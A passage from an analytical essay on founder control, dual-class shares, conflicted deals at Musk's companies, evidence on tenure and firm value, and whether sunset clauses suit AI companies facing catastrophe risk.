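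Goshen and Hamdani cite an Iowa case from 1988, *Cookies Food Products v. Lakes Warehouse Distributing*, in which the controller of a barbecue sauce company paid his own distribution company to sell the sauce. Minority shareholders objected to how much he earned from these arrangements. The court found the arrangements fair, and Goshen and Hamdani think this was because the deals had helped him carry out his vision. By then the sauce was selling well, so the court had evidence that isn't available when a founder first proposes a deal.

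### From SolarCity to xAI

Tesla's purchase of SolarCity raised the same difficulty on a much larger scale. SolarCity installed solar panels and was short of cash in 2016, when Tesla agreed to buy it for about $2.6bn in Tesla shares. Musk was chairman of both companies and owned about 22% of each, and his cousins ran SolarCity. He wanted one company to sell solar roofs, batteries and electric cars. Some Tesla shareholders sued, saying that Tesla had bailed out a failing company for his benefit.

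A high price for SolarCity gave Musk little direct profit. If Tesla overpaid by $100m, he lost about $22m as a Tesla shareholder and gained about $22m as a SolarCity shareholder. But he might have wanted to protect his reputation and his cousins' company. Because his gains and losses canceled out, even a small benefit of that kind could have tempted him to overpay.

Tesla's board did not set up a committee of independent directors to negotiate the purchase, but Tesla's other shareholders approved it by a wide margin. In 2022 a Delaware judge criticized Musk's involvement in the negotiations but held that Tesla had paid a fair price, and the state Supreme Court agreed in 2023. Goshen, Hamdani and Lund, in *Fixing MFW* (2025), think the court had little to rely on except hindsight. By the time of the trial, Tesla had become one of the most valuable companies in the world, which made it easier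 to believe in Musk's plan.

Musk's companies have since made several deals involving xAI.

| Date | Deal | Terms | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | xAI bought the social network X | Paid in shares, valuing xAI at $80bn and X at $33bn after its debts | Musk controlled both companies |
| January 2026 | Tesla agreed to invest in xAI | About $2bn for preferred shares | Tesla's board, after an advisory shareholder vote |
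| February 2026 | SpaceX bought xAI | Paid in shares, valuing SpaceX at $1tn and xAI at $250bn | Musk controlled both companies, and neither had listed |

In the advisory vote in November 2025, Tesla shareholders cast more votes for the investment than against it, but so many abstained that the votes in favor were not a majority of the shares taking part. The board went ahead two months later. The vote is some evidence of consent, though much weaker than a binding vote on a particular price would have been.

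Musk has a vision for the SpaceX deal too. According to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), SpaceX bought xAI with plans to focus on data centers in orbit. If orbital data centers are the future of AI, a company that builds its own rockets is an obvious owner for an AI laboratory. The deal closely resembles the parts-supplier example, except that the founder controls both the buyer and the seller and the sums are thousands of times larger.

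The purchase made SpaceX a riskier investment, because shareholders who had bought into a rocket company now also owned part of a costly AI business. Reuters' *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO* reports that the combined company lost $4.94bn in 2025, after a profit of $791m the year before. It spent $12.7bn on equipment and buildings for AI, which its satellite internet service, Starlink, helped to pay for with an operating profit of $4.42bn.

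Whether Musk gained at SpaceX's expense depends on the price and on how much of each company he owned. Suppose he owned 50% of xAI and 42% of SpaceX. If SpaceX overpaid by $10bn, he would gain $5bn through his xAI stake and lose $4.2bn through his SpaceX stake, for a net gain of $800m. He also received a share grant, connected partly with the merger, which he will earn only if SpaceX meets further targets for its value and for computing capacity in space. But nobody can show that the $250bn price was too high without knowing whether his plan will work.

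People who bought SpaceX shares in June can't complain much about the deal, because the prospectus disclosed it. Those who invested before February have a better complaint, although many of them will have made enough money from the listing not to mind.

Some future deals will be easier to check. Axios reports that Anthropic has a contract to buy computing power from SpaceX for $1.25bn a month. If SpaceX also sold computing power to Tesla, a judge could compare the price with what Anthropic pays. But the judge would have no comparable price for the first data center in orbit.

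### Who can approve a conflicted deal

Delaware judges review a controller's deal with her own company for "entire fairness" unless she has taken steps to protect the other shareholders. Under that standard, she has to show that she negotiated fairly and that the price was fair.

In *MFW* (2014), the Delaware Supreme Court gave controllers a way to avoid this review. The controller has to promise at the start that the deal won't go ahead without approval from both a committee of independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders' votes. If she keeps that promise and the shareholders have the information they need, judges apply the business judgment rule. In the parts-supplier example, the owners of just over 20% of the company could block the deal, since the founder's 60% wouldn't count.

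*Fixing MFW* argues that judges too often end up setting a price anyway. Its main example is the pay deal that Tesla gave Musk in 2018. He would receive shares in stages as Tesla met its targets, and to collect them all he had to raise its value from about $59bn to $650bn within ten years. Many people thought this was impossible. Tesla met the targets, and in January 2024 a judge canceled the award, by then worth $55.8bn. She noted that it was 250 times the typical pay at similar companies.

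Goshen and colleagues reply that a comparison with typical chief executives is useless if the board's whole argument was that only Musk could do the job. The reply has some merit, since $55.8bn was less than a tenth of the value Tesla had to add. But Musk already owned about 22% of Tesla, so he stood to gain about $130bn from the same increase without any award. If a large stake gives a founder a good reason to work hard, it isn't obvious why shareholders had to pay him so much more. The Delaware Supreme Court restored the award in late 2025.

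Most Tesla shareholders other than Musk voted for his pay deal in 2018. The judge gave their approval little weight because Tesla had told them that directors with close ties to Musk were independent. Goshen and his colleagues want to make such votes harder to dismiss. They argue that if shareholders knew the terms and accepted the price, the weight of their approval shouldn't depend on what the company told them about the directors. Judges could then avoid valuing a founder's vision when shareholders had agreed to the price.

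This differs from the 2016 paper, which relied more on judges than on a shareholder veto. The new position fits the theory better because the theory rests on consent. But a shareholder who doesn't know that the founder's friends negotiated the deal may not realize how closely to read it.

Delaware's legislature loosened the rules in March 2025 with SB 21. For most deals, a controller now needs only one of the two approvals, either from a committee or from the other shareholders. She still needs both to buy the others out. The law also says that someone who can't elect most of the board counts as a controller only if she holds at least a third of the votes and has power over how the company is run. The judge in the pay case had treated Musk as Tesla's controller with about 22% of the votes.

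Supporters of SB 21 reasonably complained about legal uncertainty. *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) observes that Delaware's courts had sometimes deferred to founders and sometimes stretched the definition of control to review founders' deals. Shareholders argued in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group* that the law unconstitutionally took power from the courts, but the Delaware Supreme Court upheld it in early 2026.

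SB 21 seems to accept the weaker safeguard for a founder with an unverifiable vision, because it lets the founder get a committee's approval without asking the other shareholders. *Fixing MFW* points out that a committee has to bargain without knowing what the vision is worth. The other shareholders don't know either, but they would at least be deciding for themselves how much to pay for it.

The protection a committee gives also depends on who chose its members. At Meta, even a director with no other ties to Zuckerberg owes him the seat. The directors Anthropic's trust elects would be better able to refuse a deal that favored the founders.

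Adams and Ferreira report that Bebchuk and Kastiel issued a new warning in 2026 that controllers may take more as the law constrains them less. The condition at the start of this section shows why this matters most when the founder's stake is small. If looser rules let a founder collect an extra $100m in private benefits, a founder with 42% of the company would accept up to $140m of additional losses to get them, while one with 13% would accept up to $670m.

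Delaware's rules don't protect SpaceX's shareholders, because SpaceX is a Texas company. Texas lets a company block certain lawsuits by shareholders who together hold less than 3% of its stock, and SpaceX has done so. At SpaceX's listing valuation, 3% was worth about $53bn, whereas the man who sued over Musk's pay at Tesla owned nine shares. SpaceX also requires arbitration and bars class actions, according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*.

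Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX is also exempt from some of Nasdaq's governance rules because Musk controls it. Ann Lipton, a law professor quoted by Mint, said the company was "essentially closing off every possible avenue for shareholders to have any influence at all". Musk has the largest stake of the founders compared here, so he has the strongest financial reason to look after his shareholders. He also has the most businesses that could trade with his company, and his shareholders have the least power to object. Musk has enough control of SpaceX that other shareholders can't remove him, although when he was asking for more votes at Tesla, he said he wanted "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy".

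## Has protection paid, and how long should it last?

Adams and Ferreira studied 3,290 American listings from 2000 to 2025 and found no sign that chief executives of dual-class companies stay longer than others. Critics of dual-class shares often fear that a founder with special votes will stay in charge for decades, whether or not she does the job well. Adams and Ferreira also reviewed the research on company value and concluded that nobody has yet shown whether dual-class shares raise or lower it.

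### Do special votes keep founders in the job?

Adams and Ferreira estimated how many of the first ten years after listing a chief executive could expect to stay in office. Averaging the tenures of past chief executives would mislead, because it leaves out those still in office.

| Chief executive at listing | One vote per share | Dual-class shares |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | 7.12 years | 7.25 years |
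| Someone else | 6.14 years | 5.38 years |
| All | 6.53 years | 6.24 years |

Founders with dual-class shares stayed about seven weeks longer than other founders, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But founders in general stayed about a year longer than chief executives who weren't founders. Only 21 founders in the sample, including Mark Zuckerberg, were still running a dual-class company 11 years or more after it listed.

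The estimate covers only ten years, and most dual-class listings are recent. Among companies that listed by 2015, founders with dual-class shares lasted 8.3 years on a simple average, compared with 6.1 for other founders. Adams and Ferreira think the 2015 cutoff is arbitrary, and it leaves only 61 dual-class founders, but the gap means that special votes might still matter for very long careers.

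Yifat Aran, Brian Broughman and Elizabeth Pollman compared 79 dual-class companies with similar companies that had one vote per share. Chief executives of the dual-class companies lasted a median of 5.6 years, against 4.4 years at the others. Takeovers explained the whole gap. Buyers acquired 16% of the dual-class companies and 32% of the others, and chief executives otherwise left about equally often at both.

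Aran and Pollman, in *Ousted*, describe founders who resigned under pressure even though they held most of the votes. The pressure may come from a shortage of money, angry employees or the founder's legal trouble. Adam Neumann, for example, controlled the office-rental company WeWork when he stepped down as chief executive in 2019, after investors balked at its planned listing.

Most of these pressures begin with trouble at the company. A founder whose dangerous AI model is making a lot of money would feel few of them, unless her employees or the public objected. A founder can also stop running the company but keep the votes, as Larry Page and Sergey Brin did at Google's parent company, Alphabet, in 2019. The figures on tenure therefore show who runs a company day to day, but not always who controls it.

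### Can special votes make a founder easier to replace?

Some economic models support the idea that founders need protection from impatient shareholders. In a model Thomas Chemmanur and Yawen Jiao published in 2012, a founder chooses between a project that quickly shows its quality and a more valuable one that looks disappointing at first. If shareholders can remove her, she may choose the quick project to keep her job. Dual-class shares let her choose the better project, but they also let an untalented founder shirk. Chemmanur and Jiao therefore expect companies to use dual-class shares when their founders have strong reputations and good projects take a long time. This prediction fits the recent listings of technology companies.

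More surprisingly, Daniel Ferreira, Emanuel Ornelas and John Turner (2015) argued that separating votes from cash-flow rights can make it easier for a better manager to take over.

Suppose a founder owns 60% of a company in which every share has one vote. She knows whether the company is worth $100m or $140m under her management, but a bidder thinks the two values are equally likely. He could make it worth $150m. To get control, he has to buy her stake, which would be worth $90m to him.

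If he offers $84m, she will accept in either case, and he will gain $6m. If he offers $60m, she will accept only if the company is worth $100m, in which case he will gain $30m. The lower offer earns him $15m on average, so he offers $60m. She refuses half the time, and the company then keeps the worse manager.

Now suppose that one special share carries control but no claim on profits. The founder can hand over that share and keep her 60% of the cash flow, which will be worth $90m under the new manager. She gains from the change regardless of what she knew about the company, so she has no reason to hold out for a higher price.

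This works only if she doesn't enjoy being in charge and the bidder wants to make the company more valuable. Someone who buys votes without a claim on profits may have other plans for it. Ferreira and his colleagues acknowledge this risk, and in a second version of their model they require whoever is in control to own a minimum stake.

The theory of idiosyncratic vision faces a more basic difficulty. The founder in this example knows something the bidder doesn't, but she agrees that he would run the company better. Goshen and Hamdani's founder thinks she is the best person to carry out her plan, and she may still think so after hearing everything the bidder has to say. In that case a cheap way to transfer control wouldn't help, because she wouldn't want to use it.

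The evidence on takeovers is also mixed. Scott Bauguess and colleagues studied 142 companies that switched to dual-class shares between 1978 and 1998, and found that buyers had acquired about half of them by 2004, the same rate as for similar companies. The more recent study by Aran, Broughman and Pollman found takeovers half as common at dual-class companies. Those companies had venture-capital backing, so they are more like AI companies.

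### What happened to company values?

Comparing the value of companies with and without dual-class shares can't by itself show whether those shares raise a company's value, because companies choose their own structure. If investors are eager enough to buy into the most promising companies, the founders of those companies can insist on extra votes. Dual-class companies could then be worth more than others even if the extra votes did them harm.

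Most researchers measure value by Tobin's q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the recorded value of its assets. A q of 2 means investors value the company at twice its recorded assets.

Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010), in *Extreme Governance*, studied American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002. Insiders typically had about 60% of the votes and 40% of the cash-flow rights. Companies were worth more when insiders had more of the cash-flow rights, and worth less when insiders had more of the votes.

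To deal with the problem of choice, Gompers and his colleagues looked for features that made a company more likely to adopt dual-class shares but had no other effect on its value. One was whether the company bore a person's name, since someone who names a company after himself may be unwilling to lose it. They report that the estimates stayed similar but became less certain. Adams and Ferreira doubt that the method works, because a personal name often means that a founder or his family is still involved, which could affect the company's value directly. They think the result about cash flow is more reliable, and it supports Goshen and Hamdani's preference for founders with large stakes.

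Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009) studied 503 dual-class companies between 1995 and 2003 to learn how shareholders lose when insiders have many more votes than cash-flow rights. The more insiders' votes exceeded their cash-flow rights, the more chief executives earned and the less investors valued each dollar of cash the company held. Investors also reacted worse to the company's acquisitions, and large investments in buildings and equipment added less to its value.

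One would expect these losses from a founder who spends other people's money carelessly. But the only correction Masulis and his colleagues made for companies choosing their own structure was to compare dual-class companies with similar ones. Insiders in their sample held an average of 67% of the votes and 39% of the cash flow, a ratio of about 1.7. The ratio is about 2 for Elon Musk at SpaceX and nearly 5 for Zuckerberg at Meta.

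Later studies suggest that the answer depends on a company's age. *The Life Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2024) matched 563 dual-class companies with single-class companies in the same industry that had listed at about the same time and had similar assets and profits. At the end of the year they listed, the dual-class companies had an average q of 3.20, against 2.81 for the single-class companies. When the study allowed for other differences, the dual-class companies had a higher q for about six years after listing and a lower one from the seventh.

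The companies with the early advantage had founders younger than 49 in a top job. This fits the theory of idiosyncratic vision, since a founder's plan should matter most at these companies. Over the first eight years, insiders' average stake fell from 44% to 34% while the gap between their voting and cash-flow rights widened, which may explain why the advantage disappeared. But Cremers and his colleagues acknowledge that the early advantage could also arise because companies in great demand get both a high price and founder-friendly terms. Matching companies on the previous year's profits can't remove differences in how exciting investors find them.

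### Following companies that switched

Kim, Levit and Michaely (2026), in *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares*, tried to avoid this problem by following companies that changed their structure. Between 1971 and 2022, about 230 American companies switched to dual-class shares and about 350 gave them up. Kim and his colleagues compared each company's change in value with the change at companies that kept their structure.

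In the study, the estimated effect of adopting dual-class shares was an average increase of 0.21 in a company's q, relative to similar companies. For example, if a company's q rose from 1.50 to 1.80 while that of similar companies rose from 1.50 to 1.59, the estimated effect would be 0.30 minus 0.09, or 0.21. Most of the gain lasted about five years, and nearly all of it had gone after ten.

They also measured innovation by how often later patents cited a company's patents. Citations rose after a company adopted dual-class shares and stayed higher even after the gain in value had faded. An earlier version of the study, Kim and Michaely's *Sticking around Too Long*, had found that dual-class companies became less innovative than others as they matured. The new version is more convincing because it compares the same company before and after a switch, but such a large change between versions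 is a reason to be cautious about both results.

Before they switched, these companies had moved in line with the comparison group, which makes it less likely that they were already improving. A founder could still have asked for special votes because she knew good news was coming. That is also less likely, because Kim and his colleagues got a similar result from a comparison based on differences between stock exchanges' rules in the early 1980s.

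One explanation for the pattern comes from a model in which a founder's hard work makes the company more valuable, but shareholders can't commit to keeping her afterward. If they can dismiss her, she works less in the first place. Giving her shares extra votes solves this problem, but she takes more for herself as she becomes more secure.

Here is an example with invented figures. With special votes, the founder works hard enough for the company to earn $120m a year. Without them, she works less and it earns $100m, all of which goes to shareholders because they can stop her from taking any. If she does have special votes, the share of earnings she takes in year t is

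20% × (1 − e^(−0.1t)).

The share starts at zero and rises toward 20%.

| Years since listing | Share the founder takes | Left for shareholders with special votes | Left for shareholders without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $120m | $100m |
| 5 | 7.9% | $110.6m | $100m |
| 10 | 12.6% | $104.8m | $100m |
| 20 | 17.3% | $99.2m | $100m |

Shareholders are better off with the founder's special votes for nearly 18 years. Even before then, the share price would fall below what it would be without those votes, because buyers look ahead to the worse years.

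The founder in this model works harder partly because she expects to take private benefits later. Goshen and Hamdani's founder wants control so that she can carry out a plan and share the profits with investors. Both accounts predict that special voting rights will make a young company more valuable, so we can't infer from such a gain which kind of founder the company has.

The best test would be a law that forced companies to change their structures. Belgium passed one in 1934, when it abolished dual-class shares. Moortgat and colleagues (2025) found that when this happened, share prices fell slightly at companies that had been dual-class from the start and rose at companies that had adopted the structure later, mostly after listing. This fits the idea that protection helps young companies more than mature ones, though companies that adopt dual-class shares late may differ from others in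 more than age. All the companies also reacted to the same events at the same time, so the study contains less independent evidence than the number of companies suggests.

I think these studies give investors some reason to accept a founder's special votes in a company's early years, and less reason to accept them indefinitely. None of them is decisive, and companies vary widely around the averages. Meta, for example, listed in 2012, so by the seventh-year pattern it should have been at a disadvantage since 2019, but its shares are worth several times what they were then.

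### What share prices leave out

All these studies measure what happens to investors, which would be enough if a founder's mistakes hurt only shareholders. In the racing example, racing carried a 2% chance of catastrophe and gave a company worth $1tn an expected gain of $30bn and everyone else an expected loss of $180bn. If investors judged the risk correctly, the company's value would rise by 3%, and a researcher looking only at share prices would count founder control as a success.

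The same researcher would count some kinds of caution as a failure. In an earlier example, a founder's delay cost a $10bn company $1.2bn and spared outsiders $7.2bn of expected harm, so even investors who agreed with the founder about the danger would value the shares 12% lower. Patents have the same limitation, because an invention that makes a dangerous system easier to build can collect as many citations as one that makes it safer.

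A long run of good results might not reveal the danger either. If 20 AI companies each took an independent 2% risk of catastrophe, there would be a 67% chance that none caused one. In that case, someone studying the companies afterwards would see 20 profitable decisions and no harm.

Adams and Ferreira end their review by asking whether visionary founders' power will spread beyond their companies, and when society benefits from letting them have it. The existing studies can't answer this because they rely on companies' market value, which doesn't include harm to other people.

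### One vision followed through

Meta's metaverse program suits a test based on share prices better, because most of the money at risk belonged to shareholders. In October 2021 Zuckerberg renamed Facebook to show its new direction. He believed people would increasingly work, play and meet in shared virtual worlds, using headsets and glasses, and he warned investors that the program would lose money for years. His plan was an idiosyncratic vision in Goshen and Hamdani's sense, because he expected a large return and nobody could check whether he was right.

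Meta's accounts report the results of the program through a division called Reality Labs.

| Year | Operating loss at Reality Labs |
|---|---|
| 2020 | $6.6bn |
| 2021 | $10.2bn |
| 2022 | $13.7bn |
| 2023 | $16.1bn |
| 2024 | $17.7bn |
| 2025 | $19.2bn |

The losses come to more than $83bn. With a stake of about 13%, Zuckerberg bore about $11bn of that, and other shareholders bore the rest.

Meta's shares fell from about $382 in September 2021 to about $89 in November 2022. Kim and colleagues note that investors blamed the company's dual-class shares. In an open letter in October 2022, the investment firm Altimeter Capital asked Meta to cut staff costs by at least 20%, reduce capital spending by at least $5bn a year, and spend no more than $5bn a year on the metaverse, but it could not make Zuckerberg do any of this.

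He still made some of the cuts Altimeter had asked for. Meta announced 11,000 job cuts in November 2022 and another 10,000 the following March, and lowered its planned capital spending. But the losses at Reality Labs kept growing, and from 2023 to 2025 they exceeded Altimeter's proposed limit by a total of about $38bn. In January 2026 Meta cut about a tenth of the division's staff and moved money from virtual worlds to smart glasses, which had sold better than expected.

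So far, the investors seem to have been right about the metaverse. But Meta's shares passed their old high in January 2024 and went above $700 in 2025, so anyone who kept their shares made a good return despite the losses. Zuckerberg's supporters and critics can disagree over whether to credit his patience or the cuts that investors had demanded.

Neither side can prove its case from the share price. Apple's privacy changes had made Meta's advertising less effective, and TikTok was drawing users' time away from Meta. The recovery owed a lot to better advertising, which Meta achieved partly with AI. The capital spending that Altimeter wanted to cut included computers for AI, which became far more valuable after ChatGPT appeared in late November 2022. Zuckerberg's votes protected the spending that now looks wasteful, but also some that looks farsighted.

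We also don't know what shareholders would have done with more power. They might have saved most of the $38bn, or they might have stopped the smart glasses along with the virtual worlds. Even if we knew, we would have evidence from only one company, which people remember because it is so large. Goshen and Hamdani claim that protecting many founders can be worthwhile even if some of their plans fail, so neither one expensive failure nor Henry Ford's success can settle whether they are right.

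The episode shows that a founder can respond to investors who can't outvote him. Zuckerberg still had a large stake, and Meta's employees, many of them paid partly in shares, also cared about the share price. An AI founder would face similar pressure if her plan lost money, but outsiders worry most about racing when it is profitable.

### When should special votes end?

If protection helps most in a company's early years, a sunset clause that later ends the founder's special voting rights might keep the benefit and limit the harm. Charters can end these rights in several ways.

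| What ends the special votes | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| A set number of years | The date may be too early for a good founder or too late for a bad one |
| The founder's stake falls below a set level | She decides when to sell |
| The founder dies, leaves or becomes unable to serve | She may stay on to keep her votes |
| The founder transfers her special shares | She can keep them |

In the earlier study by Kim and Michaely, about two-thirds of dual-class companies had a sunset provision, but most of these provisions depended on the founder selling or transferring shares. Only 15% of the dual-class companies that listed between 1994 and 2015 had moved to a single class by the end of the study.

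In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017) oppose special votes that last forever. They argue that even if a founder is the best leader when her company lists, she is less likely to be the best 20 years later, after the market and the technology have changed. Her stake will often have shrunk too, which gives her less reason to look after other shareholders. They suggest ending the votes after a fixed period, such as 10 or 15 years, unless shareholders unconnected with the founder agree to extend them.

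They also explain why investors can't rely on her to give up the votes voluntarily. Suppose giving them up would add $5bn to the company's value but cost her $1bn in private benefits. With a 40% stake she would gain $2bn on her shares, so she would agree. With a 10% stake she would gain only $500m, so she would refuse.

Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026), in *SpaceX’s supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, reply that shareholders' control should not expire on a fixed date. They ask readers to imagine a ten-year sunset taking control of Berkshire Hathaway from Warren Buffett in 1975. They also found that more than half of the ten best-performing dual-class companies of the past two decades had controllers who had stayed for over 20 years, and that all of those controllers did better after their first ten years than during them.

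That is weak evidence, because Sonnenfeld and Tian chose the best performers of the past 20 years, which are unlikely to have been mostly badly run during that time. Buffett is also an odd example, since Berkshire had only one class of shares until 1996. Bebchuk and Kastiel's proposal would also let satisfied shareholders renew a founder's extra votes. But Sonnenfeld and Tian accept that dual-class shares are wrong for many companies, and that they can be disastrous when an aging founder refuses to give up control.

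Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2023) think in *Dual Class Stock* that weighing founders' visions against agency costs is too crude. They would rather ask who counts as a controlling shareholder and what duties that person owes. In an earlier article, *The Problem of Sunsets*, they criticized fixed-term sunsets as arbitrary and warned that a founder may behave worse as the expiry date approaches. She might, for example, sell the company while she still controls the sale, or take what she can from it before her votes expire. They preferred sunsets tied to events such as her departure or a fall in her stake.

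Bernard Sharfman opposes mandatory sunsets. In R Street Institute's *The Demonization of Dual Class Shares*, he calls the seven-year limit favored by the Council of Institutional Investors arbitrary and says the evidence is far too weak to justify imposing it on every company. He also repeats law professor Daniel Fischel's argument that new investors can't lose by buying shares with weaker voting rights, because they will pay less for them.

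Fischel's argument is sound for investors who can judge the risk and are free not to buy. It is less convincing for savers in index funds, and it doesn't apply to people outside the company, who get no discount. Sharfman was right to call the evidence inconclusive, and the newer studies have only partly changed that.

Kim, Levit and Michaely add a new objection to sunsets, which is that a founder who knows she will lose her votes in ten years has less reason to work hard from the start. They found that companies without a sunset lost value when they gave up dual-class shares, while companies with one showed no clear change. They think this may be because founders with sunsets were already putting in less effort. Investors in those companies may also have expected the special votes to end and already allowed for it in the share price. Still, the objection deserves weight if a company's success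 really depends on one person.

Bebchuk and Kastiel's renewable term seems to me a reasonable compromise for an ordinary company. After ten years, shareholders can see how the founder's last plan turned out, even though they still can't verify the next one.

### An end date for a belief about AI risk

This compromise works much less well when the founder's main claim is that her AI system could cause a catastrophe. If she delays a model and no catastrophe follows, shareholders learn almost nothing about whether she was right. Ten years after the company lists, they may be no better able to judge her than they were at the start.

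An end date for founder protection that suits a software company may also be too late for an AI company. Suppose an AI company has a 15% chance each year of making its first decision that could cause a catastrophe.

| Sunset after | Chance that the decision comes first |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 39% |
| 7 years | 68% |
| 10 years | 80% |

A seven-year sunset would come too late to stop a reckless founder in about two-thirds of cases. In the rest, it might remove a cautious founder just before investors needed her. Zuckerberg suggested in 2025 that superintelligence might be three years away. If he was right, a seven-year sunset at a company listed in 2026 would take effect in 2033, about five years after superintelligence arrived.

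An approaching sunset could make things worse. A founder who wanted to race would have a reason to finish before her votes ran out. A cautious founder might also hurry if she thought releasing the model herself was safer than leaving it to her successors. Or she might sell the company to someone she trusted, even at a low price.

Chemmanur and Jiao suggested reducing a founder's extra votes if her company performed badly for a long time. That makes sense when her job is to earn money for shareholders. But under a sunset that depends on the share price, a founder who gave up profits to prevent a catastrophe would lose votes, and one who made money by putting outsiders at risk would keep them.

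Shareholders could instead review her control every two or three years by checking whether the company had carried out the safety work it promised, whether outside evaluators had found serious problems, and whether she had hidden any incidents. Her votes could also end when she left, because investors agreed to trust her judgment, which her successor may not have. The founders' share at Anthropic can continue through successors and has no fixed end date.

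Such a review would more easily catch a founder who broke her promises than one who kept them but misjudged the danger. It would also leave the decision to shareholders, who might remove a founder because her caution had cost them money. If the aim is to protect outsiders, someone other than shareholders needs a say in the renewal.

A company could also set different end dates for different powers. A founder's power to release a model over an independent board's objections could expire early, or never be granted, while her power to hold a model back could last longer. If she is wrong to wait, the company can usually release the model later, but a release that causes a catastrophe may be impossible to undo. Holding a model back can still do harm, by denying patients a useful medicine or letting a careless competitor take the lead, so that power should need renewing too.
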